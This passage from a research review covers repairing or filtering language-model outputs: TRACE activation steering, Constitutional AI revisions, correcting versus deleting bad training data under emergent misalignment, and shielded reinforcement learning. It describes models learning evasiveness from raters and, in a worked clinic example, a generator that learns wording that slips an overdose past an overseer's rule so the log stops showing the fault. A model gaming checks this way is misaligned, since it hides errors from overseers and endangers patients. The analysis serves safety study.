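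At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. TRACE sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns. It treats a pattern as harmful if the pattern appears disproportionately often in harmful training responses, and pairs it with the benign pattern whose average activation is closest. If $\mu_h$ is the average activation for harmful pattern $h$ and $\mu_{b(h)}$ the average for its benign partner, TRACE turns the current activation part of the way towards the direction

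$$\Delta_h = \mu_{b(h)} - \mu_h$$

and logs the two patterns.

The researchers tested TRACE on Qwen3-8B with prompts that had drawn harmful responses. The share of new responses that a classifier judged harmful fell from 87.3% to 30.6%. On prompts that had drawn safe responses, refusals rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%.

The patterns don't come with names, so Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite named each one from excerpts in three separate runs, and the researchers kept a name if at least two runs agreed on it. This named 422 of the 796 patterns common enough to include. Both ends of an edit had agreed names in only 7.9% of 462,924 edits. In the rest, an auditor would see a number instead of a name for at least one pattern.

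Patterns in harmful text were also less likely to have an agreed name. In responses that TRACE correctly detected as harmful, an average of 76% of the patterns up to detection had none, compared with 42% in responses it correctly passed as safe. Only 79 of the 283 edited harmful responses contained at least one edit from a pattern labelled harmful to one labelled benign. In a typical case, the pattern changed from instructions for cyberattacks to refusing a request for information. Garg, Yu and colleagues caution that the names describe recurring patterns and don't establish what caused an edit.

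TRACE also edited 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses, altering about 11% of the positions in an average safe response. The refusal rate hardly changed, but the researchers measured it by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". That search wouldn't detect whether a safe answer had become vaguer or less accurate.

The 7.9% figure doesn't apply to edits of visible text, because a clinician can read "day" and "week" without a third model to name them. But unnecessary edits are still a problem. The system Mulakkayala and colleagues tested changed most of the clean answers too, and a reviewer who has to read hundreds of pointless changes may miss an important one.

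The reason for an edit can also be unclear, even when the edit itself is visible. A classifier may return only a score, and a language model's written critique may be wrong even when the edit helps. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Constitutional AI* that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. An auditor who trusted an inaccurate critique in the log would have misunderstood why the revision was better.

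### Training on revised answers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic generated these critiques and revisions to train a model. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it four times, each time using a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the prompts paired with the revisions, and added ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

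In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The revision keeps almost nothing from the original, so this isn't minimal-edit repair. The fine-tuning data also leaves out the first answer and the critique, so the new model learns what to answer but not what was wrong with the first attempt.

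Each revision scored higher than the last for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Inspection showed that the first revision usually removed most of the harm. In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but also less helpful. A model trained on human ratings of both qualities outperformed the fine-tuned model on both. Bai and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning from an AI's preferences, which improved it further.

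Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Second Thoughts are Best*, also trained a model on the edits. Their data paired a situation with a bad response and a good one. In one example, Sally finds a bracelet in her mother's drawer and either takes it without asking or asks to borrow it. A program assigned weights to insertions, deletions and replacements, then found the sequence of edits with the lowest total weight that turns the bad response into the good one. It repeated this with different weights, sometimes giving a replacement the same weight as a deletion plus an insertion, so each pair gave several examples. GPT-2 medium, a small model even then, learned to read the situation and the bad response, write out the edits, and then write the good response.

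The edited responses were often too generic, so the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for fitting the situation better. The table shows how human raters scored the improvement in values on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Model | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning on all the data | 2.48 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
| GPT-2 trained on edits | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
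| GPT-2 trained on edits, with reinforcement learning | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |

Training without the written edits transferred much less well to two other datasets, especially after little training. The edits also let a person correct a poor response by changing as little as one word in the sequence, after which the model completed the rest. Raters preferred the results to those from giving InstructGPT a new prompt.

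These models are old, and a program reconstructed the edit sequences from two finished texts instead of recording real repairs. A clinic's log would contain the actual changes, which Aligner-style training could use to build a separate corrector as well as a better generator.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

An operator who finds harmful answers in training data can delete them or rewrite them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two in an experiment that used *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

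Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary chat examples. Epifano chose bad answers at random in advance and used the same selection to test both deletion and rewriting. Another model wrote the replacements, with instructions to answer the same question correctly in a similar length, format and tone. Training ran for the same number of steps on every version of the data, with three runs per version.

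The test used 56 open-ended questions, with 20 answers to each. A judge model scored the answers, and the table shows the share of coherent answers it rated misaligned. With the bad answers untouched, the share was 28.5%.

| Bad answers changed | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers barely helped, while rewriting them cut the rate by half. The difference at 10% could be due to chance. Rewriting also improved the answers to medical questions held out from training. When the change covered a quarter of the bad answers, the improvement was 12.9 points out of 100 larger with rewriting than with deletion.

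New wording alone didn't seem to help. When a model paraphrased 10% of the bad answers but kept the bad advice, the rate was 29.6%. The dataset's own correct answers lowered it to 25.1%, close to the result for the rewrites.

The experiment gives weaker support for correcting the particular answers that were wrong. Epifano also deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and rewriting. In a later experiment, the model had a short round of further training after learning from all the bad advice. Training on corrections of the original answers reduced its rate to 2.4%, on correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5%, and on ordinary chat to 14.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from good medical examples in general, which an operator could write without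 a log of repairs.

Rewriting also beat deletion by 5.1 percentage points with a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 with risky financial advice. But nearly all these tests trained only a tiny add-on to one layer of the model, and three runs are too few to detect small differences. Epifano didn't test whether prompts resembling the bad training data could still trigger the misbehaviour. The rewrites also weren't minimal edits, since they could replace everything except the question and the style of the answer.

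### Learning the overseer's mistakes

Epifano knew which answers were bad, but a clinic that trains on its own log depends on the overseer to find the bad letters. Any that remain in the log's final outputs are ones the overseer accepted.

The earlier rule that rejects "once a day" but accepts "every morning" illustrates the possible effect. Suppose that, for the prompt where the generator nearly always wrote "once a day", an editor changes 80% of the rejected drafts to "once a week" and games the rule in the other 20% by writing "every morning". The clinic then trains the generator on the accepted letters until it produces the two phrases in the same proportions.

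| Generator | "Once a day" (rejected) | "Every morning" (accepted) | "Once a week" (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Trained on repaired letters | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Trained on resampled letters | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Training on repairs makes the generator much better, but a fifth of its letters still contain an overdose. The rejection rate falls from 97% to zero, so the log no longer shows that something is wrong with this prompt. Resampling is worse than repair here because it mostly finds wording that the rule doesn't catch. With a more reliable generator and a less reliable editor, resampling would be better.

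*Constitutional AI* describes two real cases of a model learning its overseer's preferences too well. An earlier Anthropic model had become evasive on sensitive topics because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasion. In the reinforcement learning stage of the new method, too much training made some models harsh or led them to use stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewriting the principles, using several of them to judge answers, and making the AI's preferences less extreme. These steps would not reveal a fault that no principle covers.

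A clinic can limit the damage by training only on pairs that a clinician has confirmed. It should also keep a set of human-checked letters out of training, to evaluate the generator without relying on the overseer that helped train it.

### When the generator gets credit for the repair

Training can also fail in the opposite way, by teaching the generator nothing about its errors. This can happen in reinforcement learning if a filter corrects each output before the generator receives its reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent whose unsafe actions are replaced without punishment never has to learn to avoid them. The filter then has to stay on after training.

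*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that move an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions have the same closest safe action, so they all earn the same reward, however far from safe they were. The paper calls this *action aliasing*. Similarly, a letter with one dangerous error and a letter with five could be repaired into the same text and earn the generator the same reward.

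The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If $u$ is the proposed action, $\Phi(u)$ the corrected one, $r$ the reward and $c$ the strength of the penalty, the agent receives

$$r - c\,\lVert u - \Phi(u) \rVert.$$

Repair has an advantage over resampling because the size of the edit gives the generator a graded measure of its error. According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aliasing can stop learning altogether, and a penalty based on the size of the correction restarts it. For text, the penalty would depend on how edit size is measured. Changing "day" to "week" would incur almost no penalty, although the error could kill the patient.

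A flat penalty may not be enough to prepare an agent to act without a shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a snake game, and some lost 100 points for every move the shield blocked. When all the agents later played without a shield, the one that had trained without one did best.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured how much the choice of training data matters. They trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter corrected any action that would cause a collision. They then removed the filter, and also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles.

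| What the robots learned from | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, filter in the loop | 98.3% | 100% |
| The corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| The corrected actions, plus the filter's answers for simulated near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |

The standard method overvalued unsafe actions because the filter had always prevented their consequences. Learning from the corrected actions fixed most of this problem for three robots. But the filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no examples of how to escape from one. The researchers supplied these examples by inventing dangerous positions and computing the filter's response to each, without moving any robots.

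Constitutional AI resembles the last row more than the first, because it trains on the revised answers and uses prompts chosen to produce bad ones. The warning from robotics therefore applies mainly to systems that reward a generator's draft for the quality of the repaired version. It doesn't apply once the developer has stopped training the generator, because the generator will then keep making the same mistakes whether the clinic repairs, resamples or refuses.

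An agent may not need to learn to do without a filter that always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter eventually performs as well as the best safe agent, as long as the same filter remains in use, prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. No overseer of patient letters prevents every violation, so it still helps if the generator learns not to write overdoses that the overseer might miss.
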